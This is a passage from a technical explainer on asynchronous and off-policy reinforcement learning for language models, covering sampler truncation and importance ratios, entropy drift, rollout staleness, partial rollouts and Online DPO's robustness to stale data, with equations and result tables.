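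Another default can truncate sampling without the developer choosing it. According to Red Hat, vLLM loads sampling settings from the model's files by default. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) reports an example found by reading source code. Megatron-LM's reinforcement learning code leaves top-k unset, and for Qwen3 the server then fills in the model's default of 20. Combined with raw log-probabilities, this produces truncated samples whose importance ratios are falsely 1.

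A raw log-probability can't be converted afterwards to the one used for sampling without the rest of the distribution. Suppose a token with a raw probability of 0.3 was sampled at temperature 0.5. If the other two tokens had raw probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, its sampling probability was 0.196. If they had 0.35 each, it was 0.269, even though the temperature and the saved log-probability are the same in both cases.

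The meaning of the returned log-probabilities has also changed between engine versions. In 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues had to patch vLLM because its newer engine could not return the probabilities it had actually sampled from. A later thread on vLLM's forum, *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, traced a change in the definition of "processed" log-probabilities to that release. Though only a forum discussion, it is a decent reason to save the engine's version and log-probability setting with each run.

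vLLM's current documented output format has fields for token identities, log-probabilities, the set of tokens allowed at each position and the model version, including which version produced which tokens if the weights changed partway through a response. vLLM returns the log-probabilities and allowed sets only on request, and the same is true of token identities in its chat interface.

### When a checkpoint can replace a saved log-probability

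A system that kept the old weights could run them on the old tokens and compute the missing log-probabilities. But it would normally do this in the training software, and the tokens came from the inference software. Yang and colleagues split the logarithm of the token ratio into two parts, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ stands for the old weights as the trainer computes them:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{updates since sampling}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)}}_{\text{differences in software}}$$

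Recomputing from a checkpoint gives $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and therefore only the first part. The second part can be nonzero even when the weights are identical, because of engine mismatch.

The trainer can use a checkpoint to recompute a log-probability that wasn't saved if it has the exact tokens, the exact version of the weights that produced each one, the temperature, and the set of tokens the sampler could choose from at each step. The sampling and training software must also agree closely enough that their difference doesn't matter. The trainer can't recover the original value if the developer saved only text, let the sampler inherit unknown settings, or let the system overwrite the old weights.

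Recomputing log-probabilities also takes far more storage and compute than saving them. One log-probability takes 4 bytes at ordinary precision, so saving them for a response of 10,000 tokens adds 40 kilobytes. To recompute them, an asynchronous run would need a copy of every model version that still has rollouts waiting, and each copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The trainer would also have to process every response one more time. Saving the sampler's log-probabilities is therefore better in nearly every case. Recomputing them as well is still useful for measuring how much of a ratio comes from differences between the sampling and training software.

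### Restricting the current policy to the recorded tokens

Truncation needs a different fix from temperature, because no weight can bring back a missing token. The trainer can instead apply the sampler's restriction to the current policy. Let $S_t$ be the recorded set of allowed tokens at position $t$. The restricted log-probability is

$$\log \pi_{S_t}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log \sum_{v \in S_t} \pi(v \mid y_{<t})$$

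If the sampler also used a temperature other than 1, the trainer first applies that temperature to $\pi$. It then computes the ratio from the resulting log-probability and the one saved *after* truncation.

In the example, restricting the current policy to the first two tokens gives 0.6/0.9 = 0.667 and 0.3/0.9 = 0.333. These match the sampler's probabilities, so the ratios are 1, and this time 1 is correct. If later updates change the policy to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the restricted probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375, and the ratios become 0.94 and 1.125. Their average over the sampler's draws is 1, as it should be for importance ratios. Without the restriction, the ratios would be 0.75 and 0.9, with an average of 0.8.

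DeepSeek calls this method Keep Sampling Mask in its report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The inference software saves the truncation mask for each token, and the trainer applies the same mask to the current policy. DeepSeek uses truncation during training to stop extremely improbable tokens from becoming training targets. Without the mask, the old and current policies choose from different sets of tokens, which the company says destabilises training. It also found that using top-p with the mask kept the language of the model's responses consistent.

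The restriction changes the training objective to the average reward of the truncated policy, which may well be the right objective if users will get the model with the same truncation. With stale rollouts, the recorded set comes from the old policy and may differ from the set the current policy would keep. Suppose the policy moves to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A top-p of 0.8 would now keep the first and third tokens, but the record contains the first and second. Restricted to those two, the current policy still gives 0.667 and 0.333, so both ratios are 1 even though the third token's probability has quadrupled. The method corrects only for changes in the relative probabilities of the recorded tokens.

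Some trainers recompute the allowed set instead of recording it. NVIDIA's *nemo rl.algorithms.logits sampling utils*, a documentation page for the NeMo RL training library, describes a function that applies top-k and top-p to the logits and returns the resulting mask. Recomputing saves storage, but small numerical differences can move a token across the boundary. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the sets, about 0.06% of the sampled tokens fell outside them, or roughly one token in a response of 2,000. Such a token would have a restricted probability of zero and a log-probability of minus infinity, so they added it back to the set. For stale rollouts, recomputing the set would also require the old weights, which makes recording it more attractive.

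### How a constant advantage moves the policy

The wrong sampling distribution has a second effect, on the baseline. Add a constant $c$ to every advantage. If the tokens really come from the current policy, the extra gradient at each position averages to zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline is harmless in REINFORCE. If they come from a different distribution $\mu$, the terms no longer cancel. Since $\mu$ stays fixed while the weights change,

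$$c\sum_v \mu(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v) = c\,\nabla\sum_v \mu(v)\log\pi(v) = -c\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$$

Adding a positive constant therefore reduces the policy's divergence from the sampler, while adding a negative one increases it. This agrees with what Le Roux and colleagues proved for old data, since subtracting a positive baseline is the same as adding a negative constant.

The three-token example shows where the cancellation fails. Assume each token has its own adjustable logit. Drawing a token with advantage $c$ raises its logit by $c$ times one minus its probability, and lowers every other logit by $c$ times that token's probability. Under exact sampling, the third token's logit rises by 0.9$c$ on the 10% of draws that pick it and falls by 0.1$c$ on the other 90%, so its average change is zero. Top-p never picks the third token, so its logit falls by 0.1$c$ on every draw.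 The average changes in the three logits under top-p are 0.067$c$, 0.033$c$ and −0.1$c$, which is $c(\mu-\pi)$.

Exact importance ratios normally make a baseline harmless again. Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026) state this result in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* for samplers that can produce everything the policy can. Temperature alone meets this condition, but truncation doesn't. In the example, both possible draws have a token ratio of 0.9, so the ratio only shrinks the changes to 0.06$c$, 0.03$c$ and −0.09$c$. Wang and colleagues prove that no weighting of the sampled tokens can remove this average change, except setting every weight to zero. Restricting the current policy to the allowed tokens makes it equal to $\mu$ on fresh data, and the change disappears.

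A constant can be present in practice even though methods such as RLOO and GRPO give advantages that sum to zero over a group of responses, because many losses count every token equally and so give long responses more weight. For example, if a correct answer of 500 tokens has an advantage of 0.5 and a failed one of 1,500 tokens has an advantage of −0.5, the average over tokens is −0.25. Wang and colleagues call this average the *net advantage*. It is usually negative because wrong answers tend to be longer.

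A developer can accidentally flip the sign of the net advantage. Responses that reach the length limit have no final answer, and some training recipes count them as failures. Others exclude them from the loss but still count them as zeros in the group's average reward. In the example, excluding the long failure this way leaves only the correct answer in the loss, and the net advantage becomes +0.5.

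### The sign-law experiments

Wang and colleagues tracked this drift through the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over tokens. They prove that the direction of the drift depends on the type of sampler. Top-k, top-p and temperatures below 1 all favour likely tokens more than the policy does. With any of them, a positive constant lowers entropy and a negative one raises it. Temperatures above 1 reverse both effects. The theorem assumes small steps and a separate logit for every token and prefix, so whether it holds for a real network has to be tested.

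To test it, they trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems for 15 steps. The truncated runs kept the 20 most probable tokens and then applied a top-p of 0.95. The table gives the average change in entropy per step, in thousandths of a nat (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms):

| Sampling and correction | Over-length responses excluded | Over-length responses counted as failures |
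|---|---|---|
| Truncated, no correction | −9.4 | +11.9 |
| Truncated, current policy restricted to the allowed tokens | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Exact | −0.4 | −1.1 |

The choice matters a great deal under truncation but makes almost no difference under exact sampling. Runs at a temperature of 1.2 without truncation reversed the order, as the theorem predicts. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same directions, but its entropy responded only about an eighth as strongly.

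The researchers then used the gap between the two columns to compare corrections. Exact token ratios left 98% of the gap. This is close to what the theory predicts, because the allowed tokens held 99% of the probability on average, which made the ratios about 0.99. Taking four clipped updates on each batch made the gap seven times as large, partly because there were four steps instead of one and partly because each step had about 1.7 times the effect.

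This conclusion held in a small simulated task with stale rollouts, from 2, 8 or 32 updates earlier. Clipped importance ratios removed the effect of the old weights. Under truncated sampling, the response of entropy to the net advantage stayed between 83% and 101% of its value with fresh rollouts. A ratio against the old policy's untruncated probabilities can correct for that policy's age, but the tokens were sampled from the truncated distribution.

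The drift also costs accuracy. The researchers took a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model that had already trained for 20 steps with uncorrected truncation, and trained it for 10 more steps under different rules. It scored 78.7% on held-out problems at the start. These are the averages over four runs each:

| Rule for the last 10 steps | Held-out problems | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
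| Truncated, no correction | 75.3% | 85.0% | 36.9% |
| Truncated, net advantage set to zero | 83.5% | 92.4% | 48.8% |
| Truncated, current policy restricted to the allowed tokens | 84.2% | 91.5% | 50.0% |
| Exact sampling | 84.0% | 92.2% | 49.6% |

Restricting the current policy gained 8.8 points over doing nothing, and it helped in all four runs. With so few runs, the 95% interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.1 points. Some of the gain may be recovery from the first 20 steps, since every run started from a model already affected by drift. The difference after 10 steps might be smaller if the runs started from an unaffected model.

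Setting the net advantage to zero looks just as good here and only requires a baseline that weights each reward by the response's length, but the benefit does not last. A second source of drift remains because failed responses contain more positions where the model is unsure, and truncation removes more probability at those positions. Pushing the policy away from the sampler spreads its probability further, so truncation removes even more and the next push is stronger.

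In 100-step runs of the 2-billion-parameter model, counting over-length responses as failures without any correction reduced held-out accuracy from about 46% to zero by step 50. Setting the net advantage to zero delayed the rise in entropy by 17 or 18 steps, but accuracy still fell to 23% by step 50. Runs that restricted the current policy to the allowed tokens reached 69% at step 100. A baseline that cancels both sources of drift at every step reached 68.7%, but it requires the same information about the allowed tokens.

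The researchers also cite a test of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by contributors to TRL, a popular training library. After 300 steps, entropy was 3.63 with top-p truncation, even though that run computed its ratios against the truncated distribution. It was 0.69 without truncation and 0.54 with both truncation and the restricted policy. The pattern is the same, though each figure comes from a single run.

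### How many projects leave the sampler uncorrected

To find out how common the problem is, Wang and colleagues went through 123 technical reports, papers and public training recipes. They left 18 out of the count because they had searched for those specifically among frameworks that truncate by default. Of the other 105, 50 did not disclose how they sampled during training. The remaining 55 divide as follows:

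| Training sampler | Number |
|---|---|
| No truncation, and the trainer applies the sampling temperature | 46 |
| Truncation with a correction | 2 |
| Truncation without a correction | 5 |
| Temperature that the trainer does not apply | 2 |

Seven of the 55 (13%) trained with an uncorrected sampler. The count treats importance ratios as no correction, which is fair for truncation but strict for temperature, because exact ratios do correct for temperature. Most reports on large models are among the 50 that disclose nothing, so the figure describes public recipes and may not hold for the companies that train the largest models.

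The same survey covers 19 trainers, and 11 of them have no correction for truncation. Most of the 11 are unaffected unless a user changes the settings, because they sample from the full distribution by default. ROLL is an exception. Its defaults are a temperature of 0.95, a top-p of 0.7 and a top-k of 50, and its trainer corrects for none of them. Several frameworks added corrections during 2026. Some, such as prime-rl, now record and reapply the allowed sets automatically, while the reinforcement learning code in PyTorch's torchtitan does not allow a top-p below 1.

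## What staleness is and how it arises

The *staleness*, or *lag*, of a token is the number of updates the model has received since the inference engine sampled that token. If version 10 of the weights produced a token and the trainer now holds version 14, the token has a lag of 4. A token with a lag of 0 is on-policy. Lag doesn't depend on elapsed time, so a rollout stored on disk for a month becomes no staler if nobody trains the model during that month.

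One response can contain tokens of different ages. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, define the lag of a whole response as the average over its tokens:

$$\bar k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (j - v_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $v_t$ is the version that sampled token $t$, and $j$ is the version the trainer holds when it uses the response.

### Four measures

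Published reports use the word for at least four different quantities:

| Measure | What it tells | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Updates since sampling | How many optimiser steps separate the two policies | How far each step moved the policy |
| Synchronisation interval | How many steps pass before the inference engine gets new weights | Time spent generating and waiting |
| Mini-batches per generation round, $N$ | How many updates one round of rollouts has to last for | Any lag from before the round of training began |
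| KL divergence between behaviour and current policy | How differently the two policies write | Why they differ |

The same setting can therefore be reported as very different numbers. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 with 5 gradient steps between deliveries of new weights and accepted rollouts up to 8 deliveries old, so its limit is 8 in deliveries and 40 in gradient steps. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) uses "staleness" for the number of mini-batches per round. At its highest setting of 16, the average lag is 7.5 updates.

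Batch size also affects lag when it is counted in updates. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) calculated in *PipelineRL* that an asynchronous system with 128 GPUs and batches of 128 responses could lag by at most about 133 updates. With batches of 2,048 and the same number of responses in progress, the maximum would be about 8, because each update uses 16 times as many responses. A lag limit is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size and the learning rate.

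Lag counts updates, but the learning rate determines how far each update moves the policy. Rollouts with a lag of 8 at a tiny learning rate may be closer to what the current policy would write than rollouts with a lag of 1 at a large one. In the two-answer example, let the weight $\theta$ start at 0, which gives A a probability of 0.5. Eight updates that each raise $\theta$ by 0.01 move $\pi(A)$ to 0.52, while one update that raises $\theta$ by 0.5 moves it to 0.62. The KL divergence between the old and new policies is 0.0008 nats in the first case and 0.031 in the second, about 39 times as much.

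It seems best to use "staleness" only for the count and to report the divergence next to it. A trainer can estimate the divergence with little compute by averaging $\log\mu - \log\pi$ over the sampled tokens, though this estimate also includes any engine mismatch.

Piché and colleagues used another measure of change, the effective sample size. For $n$ samples with importance ratios $w_i$, its normalised form is

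$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size, as a fraction of the number of responses, equals 1 when all the ratios are the same. If half the ratios are 1.6 and half are 0.4, it is 0.74, so 100 old responses are worth about 74 fresh ones. In one set of experiments, the run with the highest maximum lag would have ranked last by that measure, but its effective sample size was roughly the same as that of a run that took only 8 updates per round.

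A small average change in the policy can still do harm. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* tests whether each old token can still count as on-policy. Between 80% and 95% of tokens passed, even at 16 mini-batches per round, but average accuracy fell for every algorithm as the number of mini-batches rose from 4 to 16.

### How rollouts get old

Li and colleagues split the lag of a response into the part that builds up while the engine is still writing and the part that builds up afterwards. If $c$ is the trainer's version at the moment the response is complete, then

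$$\bar k = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c - v_t)}_{\text{generation}} + \underbrace{(j - c)}_{\text{waiting}}$$

Suppose version 10 of the policy wrote the first half of a response, version 14 wrote the second half, and the trainer uses the response at version 16. The two halves have lags of 6 and 2 versions. The average lag is 4, of which 2 come from generation and 2 from waiting after the response was finished. The response has no single true age, so a limit of 5 would admit it if applied to the average lag but reject it if applied to the oldest token.

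Even in synchronous training, rollouts can become stale when a developer splits one large batch into several updates, because some rollouts wait while the policy changes. Developers do this because inference engines are most efficient when they generate many responses at once, while the model may learn better from smaller batches. *RAPID* (2025) reports that this cut training time by 11% to 34% on three benchmarks, with similar or better accuracy.

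A pipeline that trains on the previous round's rollouts while generating the next batch adds a full round of lag. With one update per round, as in the chatbot run of Noukhovitch and colleagues, every rollout is exactly one update old. With $N$ updates per round, the lag ranges from $N$ to $2N-1$ updates, instead of 0 to $N-1$ without the overlap.

Queues add lag in proportion to their length. Each update makes every rollout in the queue one version older, so if the trainer takes 500 rollouts per update, a queue of 4,000 adds 8 updates of lag. If generation is faster than training, the queue keeps growing, but the extra rollouts don't speed up training because the trainer is already busy. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates lag from the state of a central queue and measured timings, and limits it by bounding the queue and sending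 out new weights after every training step.

Methods such as GRPO add another wait. They compare a group of responses to the same prompt, so the trainer can't use any of them until the slowest is complete. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* gives this as a reason for sampling only one response per prompt. The effect grows with group size. If 1% of responses are extremely long, a group of 8 has about an 8% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 128, the size Microsoft AI uses, has about a 72% chance.

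A replay buffer stores rollouts so that the trainer can reuse them, and a rollout is older each time it is reused. In this case the developer chooses staleness to get more learning from each rollout, because rollouts take a lot of compute to generate. Replay buffers don't always hold old rollouts, though. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes one that discards anything more than one optimiser step old.

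### New weights in the middle of a response

Generation lag depends on how many updates the trainer completes while the engine writes one response. If the longest response takes five minutes and an update takes 20 seconds, the response's first token is 15 updates old when its last token appears. Adding training hardware increases the lag because updates get faster while the engine still has to generate each response one token at a time.

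The engine can reduce the lag of later tokens by loading new weights while it is generating. Piché and colleagues trace this idea to SEED RL, a 2019 system that changed the policy during an episode of a video game. Its predecessor, IMPALA, kept the policy fixed until the episode ended. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a superhuman level, also used an asynchronous form of PPO.

In PipelineRL, the engine pauses briefly after each optimiser step, loads the new weights and continues every unfinished response from where it stopped. A response generated by several versions of the model in this way is called a *partial rollout*, and its earliest tokens come from the oldest version. In synchronous training with several updates per round, by contrast, all tokens in a mini-batch have the same lag, and each mini-batch is staler than the one before.

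Changing weights in mid-response raises a problem with the engine's memory. For each earlier token, the engine stores intermediate results called keys and values, which it uses to compute later tokens. The old weights produced this *KV cache*. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026), in *[WIP] Partial Rollout vs Consistent Rollout in LLM RL*, compare three ways of dealing with it:

| Method | Cost | Distribution of the next token |
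|---|---|---|
| Recompute the cache with the new weights | Repeated processing of the whole text so far | Exactly the new version's |
| Keep the old cache | None | A mixture of old and new that matches no version |
| Finish each response with the weights that began it | Later tokens are staler, and the engine must hold several versions at once | Exactly the old version's |

Recomputing takes much more work as responses get longer. If new weights arrive every $K$ tokens, a response of $L$ tokens needs $L/K$ recomputations, and the attention step in each one takes work proportional to the square of the text's length so far. The total attention work grows as $L^3/K$, so doubling the response length multiplies it by eight. The rest of the network's work grows with the square of the response length and matters more for short responses.

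Keeping the old cache requires no extra computation, and Piché and colleagues tested how much it distorts the output. They saved a checkpoint after every update of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then generated responses of up to 2,048 tokens while switching to the next checkpoint about every 64 tokens, up to a lag of 32 checkpoints. Starting from three points in training, they measured how far the resulting mixture diverged from the newest checkpoint. Divergence was only slightly higher with the old cache than with a recomputed one, and in both cases it was much lower than for responses generated entirely by an old checkpoint. This is good evidence that the distortion is small for short responses. Tong and colleagues expect it to grow with longer texts and larger updates, but their post is a work in progress without experimental results.

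They also argue that an old cache complicates importance sampling because the distribution is hard to specify. This is a serious problem when log-probabilities are recomputed from a checkpoint, but it matters much less if the system saves them during sampling. The engine computes the mixed distribution to sample from it, so the saved value gives the right denominator for the importance ratio, even though no version of the model would reproduce it. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a system that saves each token's log-probability this way while model versions change within a response.

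When different policy versions generate parts of the same response, no single behaviour policy can describe the whole batch. Two responses to the same prompt may begin with the same token, which version 10 sampled with probability 0.3 in one case and version 12 sampled with probability 0.4 in the other. Tong and colleagues therefore give each response its own behaviour policy, made up of the versions that generated its parts. The product of the response's token ratios then gives an unbiased estimate, as it would for a single old version.

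Piché and colleagues also measured the gain in speed. With 128 GPUs and 17,000 mathematics problems, the same Qwen model reached a given reward about twice as fast as it did under synchronous training with 32 updates per round. They chose 32 because it was the largest number at which synchronous training remained stable; at 64 it diverged. Nearly all the gain came from producing samples faster, since rewards after a given number of samples were about the same as with 8 or 16 updates per round. The factor of two is approximate because they partly estimated the synchronous system's speed from smaller measurements.

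### Old rollouts are often hard problems

A system can enforce a lag limit by making part of it wait or by discarding old rollouts. Discarding them removes rollouts on hard problems more often than rollouts on easy ones, because hard problems tend to need long responses, and the model is updated more times while a long response is being generated. Microsoft AI reports that in its own training, the longest rollouts were typically on the hardest problems and became more off-policy as it raised the length limit.

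The importance ratio doesn't correct for this, because its denominator is the probability that the engine generated the response and doesn't include the probability that the response passed the limit. If every short response passes but only a quarter of long ones do, long responses are four times too rare in the training data relative to short ones.

Li and colleagues found two signs of this effect. When they sampled from a fixed policy, groups of responses to problems with lower accuracy tended to have larger lags. When they trained with a rule that discarded the stalest rollouts, the model received higher training rewards late in the run than one trained synchronously, but scored lower on held-out benchmarks. One would expect this if the rule had made the training problems easier. They reasonably call the bias "potential", because other differences between the runs could also have affected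 the rewards.

Their remedy, called PACE, decides separately how much to discard and what to discard. The amount depends on the queue. If the queue holds 1,000 rollouts and the target is 800, PACE aims to reject 20%, and smooths this figure over time. To choose the rollouts, it gives each one a score:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = K_{\text{wait}} + F \cdot K_{\text{gen}}$$

Waiting lag counts in full. The factor $F$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much the policy has changed on that response. When new weights interrupt a response, the engine recomputes the log-probabilities of the existing tokens and averages their absolute differences from the saved ones. A response whose average difference is small compared with other recent responses gets an $F$ close to 0, so a long response is not penalised for its length if the new policy is about as likely to generate it.

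The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. In the multi-turn task the model could also run Python code.

| Training method | Single-turn, 8-billion-parameter model | Multi-turn, 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, nothing discarded | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Discard by total lag | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| Discard by adjusted generation lag only | 36.2% | 44.2% |
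| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

Discarding by total lag helps despite the selection effect, and sparing the long responses adds about 2 points in both tasks. A difference of 2 points is suggestive at most, because Li and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint within 300 steps and picked it by its score on the same benchmarks. Another possible cause of the large gap between PACE and unfiltered training in the multi-turn task is that the PACE runs had four GPUs for generation and the unfiltered run had two.

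PACE keeps most of the speed of asynchronous training. On six GPUs, a PACE step took 28.2 seconds, compared with 26.2 for unfiltered asynchronous training and 97.0 for synchronous training.

Waiting for rollouts instead of discarding them avoids the bias but loses some of this speed. According to Li and colleagues, Meituan's DORA system allows a fixed-size window of model versions and moves the window forward only after every rollout from the oldest version has reached the trainer.

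### Lag limits in current systems

Training on slightly old rollouts is now normal. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) states that most training frameworks use rollouts from several updates earlier, and treats this as the standard form of GRPO. The amount of lag that developers accept varies widely:

| System | When new weights reach the engine | Maximum lag |
|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | After every optimiser step | 1 step; older rollouts discarded |
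| MAI-Thinking-1 | After every 5 gradient steps | 40 steps; older rollouts discarded |
| PipelineRL experiment | After every optimiser step | About 49 steps observed |

The last figure is a conversion from samples to updates. Piché and colleagues report that some tokens were more than 50,000 samples old, and each update used 1,024 samples.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared off-policy limits of 4 and 8 in a system similar to PipelineRL, found that they performed equally well, and adopted 8. It also compared this kind of streaming system with one that alternates between generating a large batch and training on it in several updates. The streaming system reached a higher performance plateau, and did so faster, which the paper attributes to fresher data. Few other design choices it examined had such an effect, which suggests that how a system produces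 lag can matter more than a moderate change in the limit.

Microsoft AI's run had a seemingly generous limit of 40 steps, but it used large batches, of up to 12,000 responses, and a low learning rate, both of which make old rollouts less harmful. When Microsoft AI raised the maximum response length, it also cut the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $9 \times 10^{-7}$ so that the policy would change less while the engine generated long responses. Its largest job used 4,096 chips for generation and 768 for training. A synchronous version would have left one group or the other idle for much of each step.

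Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent with about a trillion parameters, whose rollouts are long software tasks. To keep training stable, Cursor mainly tries to keep the samples as close to on-policy as possible. It sends new weights to the inference engine after every training step, and the engine can load them mid-rollout. One update changes the weights so little that the compressed difference is only a few gigabytes, so Cursor could send it to inference clusters in the United States and Europe through ordinary cloud storage.

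It is hard to say how much each extra step of lag speeds up training. Microsoft AI describes its gain only as substantially higher throughput. *AReaL* (2025) reports training up to 2.57 times as fast as the best synchronous systems, but that figure includes gains from other engineering improvements as well as from asynchrony.

### Overlapping the work without staleness

Overlap doesn't always require old rollouts. Lu and Luo (2025), in *Periodic Asynchrony*, run generation and training at the same time within each step and change the weights only between steps:

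1. The system waits until the queue is empty and sends the current weights to the inference engine.
2. The engine starts on a full batch of prompts and puts responses into the queue as they finish.
3. The trainer takes each response from the queue, computes its gradient and adds it to a running total, without changing the weights.
4. After the last response, the trainer makes one update with the total.

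All the responses come from the weights that the update changes, so their lag is 0. Their order of arrival doesn't matter, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

As with a pipeline that runs one step behind, the speedup can't exceed a factor of two in theory. Lu and Luo compared the method with their own synchronous system:

| Model and task | Tokens per second per device, synchronous | Periodic asynchrony | Speedup |
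|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, mathematics | 100 | 192 | 1.9 |
| 32 billion, mathematics, 16,000-token limit | 26 | 33 | 1.3 |
| 32 billion, mathematics, 8,000-token limit | 47 | 77 | 1.7 |
| 7 billion, school mathematics | 218 | 438 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 billion, school mathematics | 629 | 1,510 | 2.4 |

The last result exceeds the theoretical limit, probably because the two runs also allocated GPUs differently. The asynchronous run used three times as many GPUs for training as for generation, while the synchronous run divided them equally. Accuracy was similar with and without overlap in all five comparisons.

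Like synchronous training, the method has to wait for the slowest response in each batch. If one response takes 60 seconds longer than the others, most of the hardware sits idle for that minute, whereas a system that tolerates some lag would keep working. Staying on-policy also limits the method to one update per batch.

Lu and Luo keep a copy of the model from the previous step and use it as the old policy in GRPO's ratio. But the current weights generate the rollouts, so the correct ratio is 1 for every token, apart from engine mismatch. If their code follows this description, it divides by the probabilities of a policy that didn't generate the responses, and the loss treats fresh data as if it were one update old.

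## The asynchronous RLHF experiments of Noukhovitch and colleagues

Researchers had trained video game-playing systems on slightly old data for years before anyone studied the practice carefully in language models. Noukhovitch and colleagues released the first systematic test in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR in 2025. They asked how much staleness RLHF can tolerate before the loss in quality outweighs the gain in speed. The closest earlier evidence they found was one experiment in the appendix of a 2024 paper by Tang and colleagues, which suggested that older data lowers performance.

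### The summarization set-up

Most of the experiments train models to summarize Reddit posts. The policies are open models from the Pythia family, with 410 million, 1 billion or 2.8 billion parameters. A "gold" reward model stands in for human judges, and the policy trains only against a proxy reward model, as in the overoptimization experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The gold model has 6.7 billion parameters.

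At the end, the gold model compares the policy's summaries with human-written ones. The policy's *win rate* is the share of these comparisons that its summaries win. Before reinforcement learning, the three policies had win rates of 25.4%, 26.8% and 35.2%.

Each run uses 131,072 summaries of up to 128 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Each update uses 512 summaries, so a run has 256 updates.

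The researchers also estimated how far each policy had moved from its starting model by measuring that model's perplexity on the policy's summaries, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability. Perplexity is only a rough substitute for the KL divergence, because the divergence also depends on how varied the policy's outputs are. A policy that learned to repeat the starting model's most probable phrasing would have a low perplexity but a large divergence.

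### Performance as the data gets older

The first experiments control staleness through $N$, the number of mini-batches per generation round, without running anything in parallel. At $N = 1$, every update is on-policy. At $N = 64$, the largest setting, the run has only four rounds, and the policy generates 32,768 summaries in each. The last update of each round uses summaries generated 63 updates earlier.

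PPO's win rate was highest at $N = 1$ and fell as $N$ grew. But when the researchers plotted win rate against divergence from the starting model, all the runs lay on the same curve. At equal divergence, a policy trained on old data was about as good as one trained on fresh data. Stale data seems to have slowed learning without making the policy exploit the proxy's errors any sooner. Clipping is a likely cause of the slowdown, since it removes the gradient from tokens whose probability has already changed enough, and more tokens reach that point as the data ages.

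The learning rate may explain some of the decline. The researchers list only one for PPO, $3 \times 10^{-6}$. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) later showed that the largest stable learning rate falls as the interval between deliveries of new weights grows, so a rate that suits $N = 1$ may be too high for $N = 64$.

### Online DPO

Noukhovitch and colleagues ran the same test on three other methods: Proximal RLOO, which uses a ratio and clipping, with two summaries per post; Online DPO; and a simple control called Best-of-2. Online DPO was the most robust to stale data.

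Call the higher-reward summary in each pair $y^+$ and the other $y^-$. The loss that Online DPO minimises is

$$L = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad z = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The quantity $z$ measures how much more the policy now favours the better summary than the starting model did. The coefficient $\beta$ was 0.1 in these runs. Minimising the loss moves the weights along

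$$-\nabla_\theta L = \beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-)\big]$$

so each update makes the better summary more likely and the worse one less likely. The probability under the policy that wrote the summaries doesn't appear anywhere. This isn't an importance-weighted estimate of the reward gradient, and it needs no saved log-probabilities.

The factor $\sigma(-z)$ reduces the effect of pairs that the policy has already learned. It is 0.5 when the policy still equals the starting model. If training has since widened the gap between the two log-probabilities by 20, then $z$ is 2 and the factor is about 0.12, so the same pair has about a quarter of its original effect. The trainer computes $z$ with the current weights at every update, so the factor reflects what the policy has learned by then, even when the pair is old.

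Best-of-2 tests whether Online DPO's robustness to stale data comes from its loss or only from picking the better of two samples. It generates the same kind of pairs but trains the policy to imitate the better summary and ignores the worse one. It tolerated stale data less well than Online DPO, so picking the better sample isn't enough to explain the robustness. Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that the contrastive loss, which compares the two summaries, is the likely reason. The comparison is slightly uneven because they used a third of the learning rate for Best-of-2, which overfitted quickly.

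Contrast can't be the full explanation, though, because RLOO with two samples is contrastive too. Without its ratios and clipping, the RLOO update is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R(y^+) - R(y^-)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-)\big]$$

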